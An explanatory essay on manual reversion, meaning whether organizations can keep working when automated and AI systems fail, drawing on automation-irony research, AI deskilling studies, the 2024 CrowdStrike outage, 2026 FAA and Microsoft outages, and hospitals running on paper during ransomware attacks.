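# Manual reversion: whether organizations can still work when their automated systems fail

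## What manual reversion is and what it depends on

Manual reversion means people taking over work that an automated system normally does, after a fault, an attack or a decision to switch the system off. For example, nurses write drug orders on paper while the electronic record is down, and pilots fly by hand after the autopilot disconnects. An organization's reversion capacity is how much of the work it can do this way, at what quality and for how long.

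Engineers were writing about the problem in the early 1980s, when it mostly concerned control rooms and cockpits. AI has since brought it into offices. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) reports that AI now generates about three-quarters of new code at Google, with engineers approving it. When the assistant is unavailable, an engineer has to do the work unaided. Adoption figures do not show whether institutions keep the procedures, staff and skill to work without the system. Institutions that do not keep them will find it hard to refuse the system or shut it down.

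Plans for a breakdown often mix manual reversion with two other responses. An organization can repair the failed system (restoration) or switch to another automated system (failover), such as a standby data centre or a rival supplier's AI model. Both return the work to a machine. NIST's *contingency planning* (2016), a reference page from the US standards institute, groups manual processing with alternate equipment and alternate sites, and describes the manual option as typically acceptable only for short disruptions. That limit is sensible when the system will be back within days. It fits badly when an organization has stopped trusting a system or a supplier has withdrawn it, because the manual period then has no end date.

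Failover also has a weakness. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that safeguards that look separate can fail together if they rely on the same infrastructure. A second AI model in the same cloud region is no help when the region goes down, and no second model helps an organization that wants the work done without AI. Manual fallbacks can have the same flaw, for example when the plan that is supposed to be on paper is a file on the network drive.

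### What people need in order to take over

Suppose a grocer's tills go down on a Saturday morning. To keep selling by hand, the shop needs a card explaining how to write a paper receipt, enough cashiers for slower work, cashiers who can add up a basket without a screen, a price list kept outside the tills, a cash float and receipt pads, a manager with the authority to order the switch, and enough of all this to last until the tills return. If only the price list is missing, nobody can charge for anything. If the shop has the list but the only manager with that authority is on holiday, customers still have to wait. The requirements behave more like factors in a product than items in a sum, so if any one is missing entirely, the shop can sell almost nothing by hand.

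The receipt card is a small example of a downtime procedure, the written instructions, forms and roles that staff use while a system is unavailable. Such a procedure is the easiest requirement to show an inspector, but it probably guarantees the least. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that procedures cannot cover every possibility, so employers train operators to follow instructions and then count on them to fill the gaps.

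The manual throughput share measures whether there are enough people. It is the work completed per day without the system, divided by normal daily demand. A benefits office that normally settles 500 claims a day and can settle 100 by hand has a share of 0.2, and the other 400 join a backlog. Estimating the share from headcount can make it look too high. Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi (2025), in *Human Resilience in the AI Era*, warn that the person best able to help may be busy elsewhere when the fallback starts, and that a team which sends every hard case to the same specialist is fragile even if it looks well coordinated.

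Those people must also be able to do the task well without the automated aid. How well a person does this is called unaided performance, and results achieved with the aid are a poor guide to it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a logic-puzzle experiment in which participants could ask for AI help in the middle phase but not in the last. In the last phase, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. The scores that the first group achieved with AI overestimated how well they would do alone. Participants chose whether to ask, so some of the gap may reflect existing differences between the two groups.

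Organizations tend to lose access to their data when a system fails, because the records are often stored in it. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) describes the same problem with AI assistants that keep track of a user's commitments and preferences. Users who leave a provider lose that history if they cannot move it to another one. Physical materials matter just as much, since a hospital ward cannot chart on paper if nobody has printed the forms.

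Manual reversion also depends on somebody noticing the failure and having the authority to act on it. Liu and colleagues write that detection has limited value when nobody may pause the system. British financial regulators approach this through the impact tolerance, which is the longest or largest disruption to a service that an organization has decided in advance it can accept. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) shows that a tolerance counting only hours of outage does not cover silent degradation, in which a system keeps answering on time while its answers get worse. For example, a lender moves into a new group of customers, and its credit-scoring model becomes steadily less accurate for them. There is no outage, so nobody has a reason to revert. Shelby proposes deciding in advance how inaccurate the scores may become before the service counts as having failed.

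The remaining requirement is endurance. Staff tire, stocks run down, and skills that were adequate in the first week may not be in the tenth. An organization that plans to retrain people once the trouble starts needs extra capability at the outset to cover what people lose before the training takes effect. Gan and Gan (2026) calculate how much in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. If new training takes four periods to take effect and people lose 10 percent of their capability in each period, an organization that needs 1 unit throughout must start with 1.372 (1 divided by 0.9³).

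### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote her five-page paper about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She argues that designers regard operators as unreliable and automate whatever they can, leaving operators with the tasks that the designers cannot work out how to automate. The operator's job then becomes an arbitrary collection of leftovers, mainly watching the automatic controls and taking over when they go wrong.

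Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators made the output swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent years monitoring may control the plant like a beginner, and will struggle to tell whether the swings come from a fault or from a clumsy correction.

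The ability to diagnose problems also fades. People readily recall knowledge they use often, and they build this kind of knowledge by acting and seeing what happens, so a classroom course is a weak substitute. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. In manually controlled plants, they might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator who has to step in quickly doesn't have that time.

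*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in software. In the study, 54 computer science students built a small web game, some with an AI agent that edited the code directly and others with a chatbot that offered only generic snippets. The agent group did the first task faster and more accurately but scored much lower on questions about their own code. When both groups then had to extend their programs without the agent, the agent group did only slightly better, and the advantage reversed once the researchers allowed for how complete each student's first version had been. The agent group knew less about the code they now had to change, though an hour of agent use had hardly reduced their programming skill.

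Bainbridge points out that operators take over because something has gone wrong, so the process needs unusual actions. The job calls for someone more skilled and less burdened than average, but the operator is out of practice, and their own corrections add to the workload.

Asking the operator only to monitor does not solve this problem. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Alarms can alert the operator to problems, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm has stopped working. Automatic controls can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control, an older problem similar to silent degradation. Bainbridge's rule was that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

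She thought a plant should shut itself down when doing so is simple and cheap. If a failure unfolds within seconds, only an automatic response is fast enough, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. Manual reversion matters for work that cannot simply stop but moves slowly enough for people to take over. To prepare operators for it, she recommended a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, if that is not possible, practice on a simulator. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, the training has to teach general strategies. She also observed that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

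The paper bases its argument on other people's experiments, and simulator studies of airline pilots have since tested its claim about fading skill. Gan and Gan recently modeled its last irony mathematically, using an organization that relies on an automated checker to catch errors. The better the checker, the fewer additional errors a unit of human skill catches while the checker works, so the organization pays for less skill. In their example, the best checker raises detection from 86.8 to 99.3 percent. The organization then drops routine practice, and when the checker first fails, its staff catch 21.5 percent of errors, compared with 75.0 percent at an organization with the weakest checker. Rebuilding starts at once and the gap shrinks to 6 percentage points within ten periods, but the damage may happen in the first. The managers in the model foresee all of this and let the skill decline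 because keeping it would cost more than they expect it to save. Keeping enough skill to catch at least half of all errors during any failure would raise costs by about 15 percent at the organization with the best checker.

Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, reaches a more pessimistic result. He calculates the share of the work people must stay engaged in to keep their fallback skill steady as $h_{\min} = \gamma/(\varphi\pi + \gamma)$, where $\pi$ is the AI's failure rate, $\varphi$ the speed of learning and $\gamma$ the speed of forgetting. As failures become rarer, the required share rises towards 1. With his figures it is 0.75 in software development and 0.92 in radiology. He assumes that people learn only when the AI fails. Drills and simulators are meant to let them learn at other times, so the formula is better read as the share required when an organization has neither. The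 numbers in both models illustrate a mechanism and are not measurements of a real organization's reserve.

### Three ways to lose the skill

An organization may lack the skill to work without automation because its staff have forgotten it, because they never learned it, or because the people who had it have left. Deskilling is the first of these, the loss of a skill through lack of use. The remedy is regular practice without the automation, and veterans can build on what they once learned.

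Newcomers who learn a job only with an automated aid never acquire the skill to do it without one. Refresher sessions can't help them, because they have no earlier skill to restore. Medical writers call this failure to acquire a skill never-skilling, and *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing the term alongside deskilling. To prevent it, *Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests restricting trainees' access to AI in clinical care until they have developed basic competence.

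Studies have not settled how often AI use leaves such a gap. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews experiments with mixed results. Software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17 percent lower on a later quiz and saved no significant time. In a trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students, an ordinary chatbot lowered later unaided exam scores by 17 percent, while a version that gave hints instead of solutions did not detectably lower them. In an experiment with 211 participants, access to an assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, with the gains concentrated among people who used it to explain concepts. Fan concludes that no existing study supports a claim about whole populations. The results do suggest that the effect depends a lot on whether learners do the thinking themselves or leave it to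 the AI.

When skilled staff leave, practice and a better curriculum for those who remain will not soon replace their skill. The employer has to keep such people, arrange to recall them, or hire replacements while the labour market still has some. Singh and colleagues explain that employers may underinvest in maintaining skill because it is portable, so part of the return goes to the worker or a rival firm. (In their model, firms may instead invest more because good workers choose jobs that build skill.) Switching the system off does not restore the lost skill. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, calls what remains after an organization withdraws an AI system "capability debris": too few skilled staff, lost tacit knowledge and less confidence in human judgment. His account of the mechanism is plausible, but neither of his two main cases, Amazon's hiring tool and the Dutch childcare benefits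 scandal, documents this loss of capability.

The three losses can stay hidden for years. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. A drill may go well while these veterans remain, but once they retire, the organization discovers what the newcomers never learned. A single poor test result is not enough to identify the cause, which may not be a loss of skill at all. Gan and Gan distinguish between a reviewer whose competence has decayed, one who has not followed the current situation, and one who defers to the machine.

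### Dependence and power

An organization that cannot work without a system is in a weak position towards whoever controls it. The sociologist Richard Emerson gave the standard account of why. In Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, power belongs to a relation between two parties, each a person or a group, and the power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A:

$$P_{AB} = D_{BA}$$

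B depends more on A the more B wants what A provides, and less the more easily B can get it elsewhere on acceptable terms. A builder who needs capital, for example, depends less on one lender if others will lend on terms the builder can afford. Emerson listed four ways an unequal relation can become more balanced: B can want the thing less, B can find alternatives, A can come to value the relation more, or A can lose alternatives of its own, as when B's fellow customers band together.

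Manual reversion is an alternative in this sense. If a hospital buys its AI system from one supplier, a contract with a second makes it less dependent on the first but leaves it dependent on suppliers of such systems in general. The ability to do the work by hand reduces both kinds of dependence, and the size of the reduction depends on the hospital's reversion capacity. With a manual throughput share of 0.7, a hospital that refuses its supplier's new terms loses 30 percent of its daily work until it finds a better alternative. With a share of 0.1 it loses 90 percent, so it will accept much worse terms before it refuses.

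The same reasoning applies to replacing a system that performs badly and to shutting down one that has become dangerous. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that an organization may keep the legal authority and physical access to switch a system off, yet find it increasingly hard to do so because it lacks a workable alternative.

A supplier with one large customer also depends heavily on that customer. In Emerson's scheme, the advantage is the difference between the two sides' power, so losing the manual fallback gives the supplier more power over the customer but not necessarily the advantage. Emerson defined power as the resistance one party could potentially overcome in the other, so a supplier can have power without ever making a demand.

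## The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 and the outages of November 2026

A supplier can accidentally stop its customers' work. On 19 July 2024, a software update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers in airlines, hospitals, banks and government offices around the world. In November 2026, a fault at Microsoft left organizations without email for about a day, and a separate network fault led the US aviation authority to halt departures nationwide.

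People had some kind of fallback in all of these events, but a fallback can either stop the work safely or keep it going. When a lift breaks down, the brake holds the car and a technician lets the passengers out, but people still need the stairs to reach the tenth floor. An organization that can only stop work safely can switch a system off without hurting anyone, but it can't leave the system off for long unless it can do without the service.

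### How one file crashed 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, monitors computers for signs of an attack. Its sensor, installed on each machine, includes a driver that runs in the kernel, the core of Windows. The driver loads early in start-up to catch malicious software that runs before ordinary programs do. An error in the kernel can crash the whole computer, while an error in an ordinary program usually closes only that program.

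CrowdStrike updates the sensor in two ways. It releases new versions of the program code, which go through long testing, including certification by Microsoft. Between versions, it sends out small files of matching rules so that sensors can quickly recognize new attack techniques. The rules are configuration data, not code, and the certification tests used only the rule files that existed when the tests were run.

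CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a counting error in a sensor version released that February. The version added a way to detect attacks through named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. The definition file for this feature listed 21 pieces of information for the rules to check, but the sensor code supplied only 20. This caused no problems for five months because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor did not need to look for the missing value. CrowdStrike's automated tests also used a wildcard there.

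CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives the release time of the faulty update as 04:09 UTC on 19 July. The update contained two new rules, one of which required a specific value in the 21st position of a list. The program that checks new rules approved that rule because it was written to expect 21 values from the sensors. The list had only 20, so when the sensors tried to read the 21st, they read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed Windows.

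Checking the length of the list would have prevented the crash, and so would testing the new rule on a working sensor. A staged rollout, in which the company sends a file to a small group of computers and watches what happens before sending it more widely, would have spared most of the computers that crashed. After the outage, CrowdStrike introduced staged rollouts for these files and gave customers more control over when they receive them.

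Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) gives the usual estimate that the outage affected 8.5 million devices, or less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. The disruption was far larger than that share suggests because Falcon's customers include many large organizations that run critical services. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* explains that computers running Linux or macOS kept working because they do not use the faulty file, so an organization with a mix of systems lost only some of them.

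The crash also disabled the usual means of repair. An IT department normally sends a fix over the network, but a computer that crashes during start-up may not stay on long enough to receive one. The remedy, according to GeekWire, was to start each machine in safe mode, which loads only the essential parts of Windows, and delete the faulty file. If the disk was encrypted, the technician generally also needed a recovery key. If the organization kept those keys on a Windows server that had also crashed, it had to repair that server first.

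Each computer was simple to fix, but there were a great many of them. If a company had 10,000 affected machines that each took 15 minutes, and 50 technicians to fix them, each technician would face 50 hours of work, or more than four 12-hour shifts. Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers to help customers and worked with CrowdStrike on an automated fix, according to TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers*. By the evening of 29 July, ten days after the update, CrowdStrike counted about 99 percent as many Windows sensors online as before the update.

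All this manual labour went into restoring the systems, which is different from manual reversion. While the technicians went from desk to desk, nurses, bank clerks and airline staff still needed a way to do their own jobs.

### What internet scans showed about hospitals

No US body was tracking which hospitals had lost their systems. A group at the University of California, San Diego, was already scanning hospital networks for a project to detect ransomware attacks, and it used the scans to estimate the damage. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) covered 2,232 US hospitals that use the Epic health record and have at least one record-sharing connection open to the internet.

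They probed each hospital's internet addresses every three hours and counted how many responded. If the count differed by at least two standard deviations from its average over the previous two weeks, they recorded a disruption. Every two and a half hours, they also sent a request to each FHIR endpoint, a connection that lets outside apps retrieve patient records using the FHIR data standard. They counted an endpoint that did not respond as down until it responded again.

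They detected disruptions at 759 hospitals, or 34 percent. The address scans alone found 460 of these, the endpoint scans alone found 206, and both methods found the other 93. Four researchers then classified 1,098 affected services by purpose, visiting each service's web address or reading the code of its login page. They classed 239 as patient-facing, including systems for viewing scans, monitoring fetuses and reading patient records. Another 169 supported operations, such as staff scheduling, and 58 supported research. The largest group, 631 services, were unrelated to care or had a purpose the researchers could not identify.

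Most of the disruptions were short. Tully and colleagues report that 321 services, or 58.1 percent, recovered within six hours and that 43, or 7.8 percent, were out for more than 48 hours. These percentages fit a total of 553, the number of hospitals that the address scans picked up, rather than 1,098, so the figures probably describe hospitals and not individual services. The median downtime for the endpoints was 5.1 hours.

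In a statement to Fierce Healthcare, CrowdStrike called the study "junk science" (*CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*, 2025). The company objected that the researchers had not asked the hospitals whether the systems ran Windows, whether they had CrowdStrike installed, or whether a failed response meant downtime. It also apologized again for the outage.

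The objection is stronger against one method than the other. For the endpoints, the researchers counted 128 failures on 19 July, the day of the outage, against a daily average of 6.0 in the two weeks before and 10.5 in the two weeks after. Coincidence cannot plausibly explain a jump that large, even if some of the failures had other causes.

The paper gives no such comparison for the address scans, which are the only evidence for 460 of the 759 hospitals, and some of those alarms may be false. If a hospital's count followed a bell curve and each scan were independent, about one scan in 44 would fall more than two standard deviations below the average. With eight scans a day, the hospital would have about a one-in-six chance of a false alarm on a normal day. Real counts may be much steadier, but without figures for normal days it is hard to know how many of the 460 to attribute to CrowdStrike.

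The total could also be too low, because a scan from outside detects only services that face the internet. A hospital whose ward computers had all crashed could appear unaffected as long as its servers responded. Tully and colleagues add that their method has trouble detecting cloud services and systems behind firewalls.

The unresponsive endpoints do not show whether the fallback worked, including whether nurses were charting on paper, whether they had the forms, and how many patients they could treat. Press reports cited in the study describe large academic hospitals that could not open their records and cancelled elective surgery. Cancelling planned operations is a safe halt for one part of a hospital, and it frees staff to continue urgent care in another. The study has no data on what happened to patients, though researchers have examined this for the much longer outages that follow ransomware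 attacks.

### Delta and the crew schedule

Some airlines also faced disruption after their computers were repaired. United said late on Friday that most of its systems were back, according to CRN's *Microsoft*, but it was still warning passengers of delays on Saturday, according to GeekWire. Delta kept cancelling large numbers of flights for five days.

In a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 8 August 2024, Delta reported about 7,000 cancelled flights. It estimated that it lost $380 million in revenue, mainly through refunds and compensation, and had $170 million in additional expenses, mainly for customers' costs and for crews. It saved about $50 million on fuel because of the cancellations, which leaves a net loss of around $500 million.

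During the disruption, Delta told customers that at least half of its IT systems ran on Windows and that staff had to repair and restart each affected system by hand. It singled out a crew-tracking tool, which could not keep up with the number of changes the shutdown had caused. Delta said it had enough crew members but lacked a reliable way to match them to flights.

Matching crews to flights by hand is slow because each assignment depends on others. A flight needs pilots qualified on that type of aircraft and enough cabin crew, all at the right airport and with enough legal working hours left. A cancellation can leave a crew in the wrong city, so the later flight they were due to work has no crew. Suppose 50 schedulers can each fix six flights an hour, or 300 between them, while the disruption adds 400 flights an hour that need fixing. After ten hours, 1,000 flights are waiting. Some earlier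 fixes have also failed because the crews sat at the gate until their hours ran out. The airline can catch up only by cancelling enough flights to reduce the number that need fixing.

This exposes a weakness in the manual throughput share, which compares the work people can do by hand with normal daily demand. Schedulers who can handle an ordinary day on paper have a share of 1, but they may still fail after an outage because it multiplies the changes they have to make. For this kind of work, planners need to compare manual capacity with demand on a bad day. Delta's filing and customer messages do not give the number of crew changes staff made by hand, so the airline's manual capacity is unknown.

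Restarting a scheduling system does not update its records. If crews and aircraft have moved while it was down, staff have to find out where they are before the software can produce a usable plan. Delta was still cancelling flights even though it had staff and aircraft and more of its computers were working again. The cancellations kept crews from flying without the required rest or qualifications, but they stopped service for the passengers on 7,000 flights.

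The companies disagree about who was responsible for how long the disruption lasted. CrowdStrike's lawyers wrote that Delta turned down an offer of on-site help, that other airlines recovered much faster, and that the contract limited CrowdStrike's liability to less than $10 million. Delta replied that the offer came too late to be useful. Microsoft's lawyers wrote that Delta's crew-tracking system appeared to run on other companies' technology, not Windows, which is hard to reconcile with Delta's account. In October 2024 Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia court, accusing it of gross negligence for sending out an update it had not properly tested. In May 2025 a judge allowed the main negligence claim to proceed.

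CrowdStrike caused the initial crash, but its point about competitors suggests that conditions at Delta affected how long the recovery took. United's faster recovery is weak evidence that its staff were better at working by hand, because United may have lost fewer machines or restored its crew software before its schedule became unworkable.

### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs air traffic control in the United States. On the afternoon of Friday 13 November 2026, radio and radar links began to drop out at its regional centres, which guide aircraft at higher altitudes between airports. As many as 17 of the 22 centres had trouble, according to *Inside the FAA's Communication Breakdown* (Bohrer and D'Innocenzio). The FAA halted departures nationwide. This was the second time it had grounded all flights since the attacks of 11 September 2001,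 according to *Flights halted at airports across US* (Funk, 2026).

Controllers at these centres talk to pilots through remote radio stations, which are linked to the centres by a telecommunications network. On that Friday the network received more than 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which overloaded the equipment. Part of the network still uses old copper wire, which a contractor had been replacing with fibre at a remote site. Officials were considering a mistake in that work or a faulty router as possible causes. CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) cites sources who said that a network update had caused a reboot and a crash. On 16 November the FAA had still not identified the root cause, according to EconoTimes' *FAA Network Instability Disrupts 17 Centers, Prompts Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026).

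Air traffic control already relies heavily on people, so controllers did not have to take over work that had been automated. They had the skill to direct traffic but could not count on seeing the aircraft or speaking to the pilots. When a flight leaves one region, its controller makes sure it appears on the next controller's screen before telling the pilot to change frequency. Gaps in radar or radio interrupt that sequence. Michael McCormick, a former FAA manager, told Bohrer and D'Innocenzio that the fault was especially awkward because it was a "rolling outage", which would hit one centre, clear up and then hit another. Managers therefore could not simply route flights around a region they knew to be affected.

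Pilots already in the air did have a fallback. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said they landed safely using established procedures for such circumstances. US rules, for instance, tell pilots who lose radio contact which route and altitude to follow. These procedures help flights already in the air land in an orderly way, but they do not let airlines send up new ones. In most of the country, the fallback therefore only allowed service to stop safely, though ABC News' *Nearly 5,000 flights canceled nationwide* (2026) reported during the stop that a few departures continued over the ocean and in Alaska and Hawaii.

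The instability began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, and flights resumed at 8:15 p.m. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations that day, including 9,082 by major airlines. According to EconoTimes, the agency cautioned that some had causes unrelated to the stop, so the total is an upper limit on the cancellations the stop caused that day. *Legacy tech issue led to FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Konkel, 2026) reports that more than 10,000 flights were late.

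Flights remained disrupted after the network was restored, because aircraft make several trips a day and one that spends the evening in the wrong city misses its flights the next morning. Airways' *FAA Lifts Nationwide Ground Stop; Duffy Cites Legacy Network Problems* noted that recovery depended on crews, which had also been Delta's difficulty. Officials expected flights to return to normal by Sunday night, according to CBS News' *Flights expected to return to normal by Sunday night*. The stop lasted less than five hours, but the disruption took about two days to clear.

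Grounding flights is fairly safe but, unlike the shutdowns that Bainbridge favoured, very expensive, so there is a strong case for being able to run at least a reduced service. That would take working radios on a separate network and probably more controllers for each flight, since controllers without full radar have to space aircraft further apart and talk more. But EconoTimes cites figures from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, that show about 6 percent fewer controllers in 2025 than in 2015, while flights rose by about 10 percent between 2015 and 2024. The office did not connect staffing with the outage.

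### A day without Microsoft email

The Microsoft failure had begun the day before, on 12 November, when Exchange Online, which handles email for businesses that use Microsoft 365, stopped working for many customers. The outage lasted about 24 hours. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reported disruption in 74 countries.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) describes a fault that made its gateway servers, through which customers connect, stop responding under heavy load. Like CrowdStrike's defect, the fault had been present for months before the outage. Three ordinary conditions combined to produce the load: maintenance had taken some servers out of use, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved onto the same gateways, and North America was at its daily peak.

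The system's automatic failover then spread the damage. When a server stopped responding, its traffic moved to others, which became overloaded and also stopped responding. *Email stopped for a day* (Heaton, 2026) reports that more than 80 percent of the North American gateway servers were unresponsive at the worst point, and that servers in every region were having problems within about two hours. Microsoft had tested failover, but the tests did not reveal the defect. Microsoft Teams could switch to other gateways and recovered sooner, while Exchange Online had no other gateways to use.

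Many customers used the telephone instead. Schools in the United Kingdom asked parents to ring rather than write, and Kerner (2026), in *When Microsoft went down, the phone picked up the slack*, found companies relying on calls to stay in touch with customers and partners. In *With Microsoft declaring 'Code Red' fixes, how did HR respond*, BASF Canada, a chemicals company with just over 1,000 employees, told Dobson (2026) that its staff used the phone and spoke in person, and that it sent out news through a separate alert system with pop-up messages. The company rescheduled some meetings and interviews, but its main personnel processes carried on because they did not depend on Outlook. At High Liner Foods, a seafood processor, the outage mostly affected the offices, and the plants kept running.

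Falling back on phone calls kept work going, at least in part. Nearly everyone makes calls often enough to stay in practice, so this kind of reversion needs no training. But it can't handle the same volume, since a clerk can email 500 people at once but can call them only one at a time. The evidence is also thin, because the two Canadian firms were describing their own performance, and companies that coped badly have less reason to speak to a reporter.

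Public services had a harder time. The Welsh government switched to contingency arrangements, courts delayed some cases, and the GMB union reported a serious impact across ambulance and hospital trusts. A minister said the emergency and medical advice lines were unaffected and the damage was mainly to back-office work. Heaton, who advises small businesses on technology, says most businesses deal with their customers through this kind of messaging.

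Email also tolerates delay better than air travel does, because a mail server can hold a message and try again, whereas an airline cannot sell an empty seat after the flight has left. Microsoft extended its retry period from 24 to 48 hours and said that every queued message to a business mailbox eventually arrived. For invoices and routine letters, halting safely and delivering late may be good enough.

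Email was not good enough for alarms. On 13 November a faulty dosing system at a hotel in Brühl, Germany, put too much chlorine into the swimming pool. The monitoring system detected the problem and emailed a warning to the staff, but it did not reach them. The pool gave off chlorine gas, and paramedics examined more than 15 people, five of whom ended up in hospital. Heaton, relaying a report in The Register, does not establish that a prompt email would have prevented the injuries.

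The hotel presumably had telephones, but people fall back on a telephone only when they know they need to communicate, and the staff had no reason to think a message was missing. Bainbridge had asked who would notice when an alarm stopped working, and nobody may notice if the alarm is sent only by email. Heaton recommends that businesses list every warning that depends on email and give the critical ones a second route, such as a text message or a siren on site, then send a test alert to make sure it arrives.

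## Hospitals on paper during ransomware attacks

Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organization's computers or files so that attackers can demand payment to release them. A hospital that loses its records this way may work on paper for weeks. Because these attacks last longer than the CrowdStrike outage did, they give a better view of how well hospitals work on paper, which the internet scans after that outage could not show.

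Researchers have described two attacks from 2021 in particular detail. On 14 May, criminals attacked the Health Service Executive (HSE), which provides public health care for Ireland's 5.1 million people. The HSE switched off all its computer systems in response, and recovery took more than four months. *A resilient workforce* (Moore, Khurshid and colleagues, 2023) reports on focus groups held that autumn with 36 HSE staff. On 13 October, another attack locked every computer at Hillel Yaffe Medical Center, a 546-bed Israeli hospital that had almost stopped using paper. *When all computers shut down* (Abbou, Kessel and colleagues, 2024) lists what staff used in place of each system and compares eight weeks of activity with the same weeks of 2019.

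Hospitals still have to work on paper during cyberattacks. DysruptionHub's *Cyberattack diverts critical patients from Community Medical Center in Nebraska* (2026) describes a hospital that switched to paper and sent critical patients elsewhere while it replaced its computers and network. Three weeks later, Topping's *Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire diverts ambulances amid suspected cyber incident* (2026) reported that another hospital had diverted ambulances and postponed planned care.

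### One patient without electronic records

Suppose a 78-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department with a broken hip. She takes a blood thinner and is allergic to penicillin. The hospital has treated her before, but attackers locked its computers that morning.

Staff first have to establish who the patient is. Normally a barcode on the patient's wristband links to their record, and a computer prints matching labels for their blood tubes. When the systems are down, a clerk writes the patient's name and date of birth on the wristband, and staff copy them onto every form and tube. This takes time and gives staff many chances to confuse one patient with another. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies, including one in which laboratory staff reported more specimens with wrong names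 or case numbers. At Hillel Yaffe Medical Center, two midwives checked each newborn's identity and wrote labels for mother and baby by hand.

Doctors then need to know her allergies and medicines. She is in pain and may not remember them, and reaching a relative or her pharmacy may take hours. If nobody discovers the blood thinner, the surgeon may operate on a patient whose blood clots poorly. Straw and colleagues cite a study which found that ward staff were unlikely to catch an allergy missed at admission. The software that would normally warn a doctor who prescribes penicillin to an allergic patient is also down. Hillel Yaffe gave its wards laptops with mobile internet access to a national system that holds patients' records from other providers. In Ireland, the backups held only the last 7 to 15 days of basic patient data, which soon became useless.

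Staff write orders for drugs and tests on paper. A nurse has to read the doctor's writing, copy the order onto a drug chart and get it to the pharmacy. Staff may misread a dose, copy it wrongly or forget one without on-screen reminders. Straw and colleagues also collected posts from Reddit, which are unverified but cover problems that hospitals may not publish. In one, a clinician described taking six hours to get morphine orders for a dying patient.

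Paper orders can also work well. *Prescription Errors in a German Psychiatry Institution following a Cyber Attack* (Eberlein, Manaridou and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the prescriptions of 250 inpatients after a cyberattack in July 2025 stopped electronic prescribing at a psychiatric hospital in Oberhausen, Germany. Over two weekends of compulsory paper prescribing, it found two minor copying errors, both involving painkillers, and no delays or ill effects. Two errors is so few that the review may have missed some, since a chart does not show a medicine that the patient takes at home and nobody asked about. The result also may not carry over to a general hospital, because psychiatric patients tend to need fewer urgent drug changes than patients in intensive care.

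The woman with the broken hip needs blood tests before surgery. Staff at Hillel Yaffe ran only critical tests and carried the tubes to the laboratory. They received the results by telephone for a few days, until the laboratory could print them. A result given by phone is easy to mishear or to write on the wrong chart. Delays can also be dangerous. One Reddit post described a four-hour delay for a troponin test, which is used to diagnose heart attacks.

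Losing blood-type records makes transfusions riskier. The blood bank normally compares a new sample with the patient's recorded blood type, which can reveal that the tube has the wrong name on it. Hillel Yaffe had lost those records, so it gave as few transfusions as it could and referred patients likely to need blood to other hospitals.

An X-ray machine may still work when the system that stores and sends its images fails. Doctors at Hillel Yaffe photographed images with their smartphones, and Irish radiologists returned to printing film. Both methods let a doctor see the new image but not compare it with old ones. Straw and colleagues describe orthopaedic surgeons who lost the software they used to choose the size and position of implants, and cases in which doctors missed injuries because they could not readily review the scans.

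After the operation, nurses have to walk round and write down measurements that a networked monitor might have recorded automatically. They may notice a patient's gradual decline later than usual because nobody has plotted the readings. In some hospitals the call buttons failed, and staff gave patients bells and whistles to call for help. One study in the review found that the share of hip-fracture patients who developed pressure ulcers in hospital rose from 2.1 percent before an attack to 3.1 percent afterwards. Nurses may have had less time to turn patients, but a comparison of two periods cannot establish that this caused the rise.

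Patients going home need a letter for their own doctor and a prescription. Hillel Yaffe connected laptops directly to printers and had a full set of typed forms, including discharge letters, within two to three days. Elsewhere, patients who had just had surgery could not get painkillers because electronic prescribing was down. Once the computers return, staff have to enter the paper notes, and anything they overlook stays out of the electronic record. Irish staff worried that they had lost track of patients who still needed an appointment, and they had no procedure for finding them.

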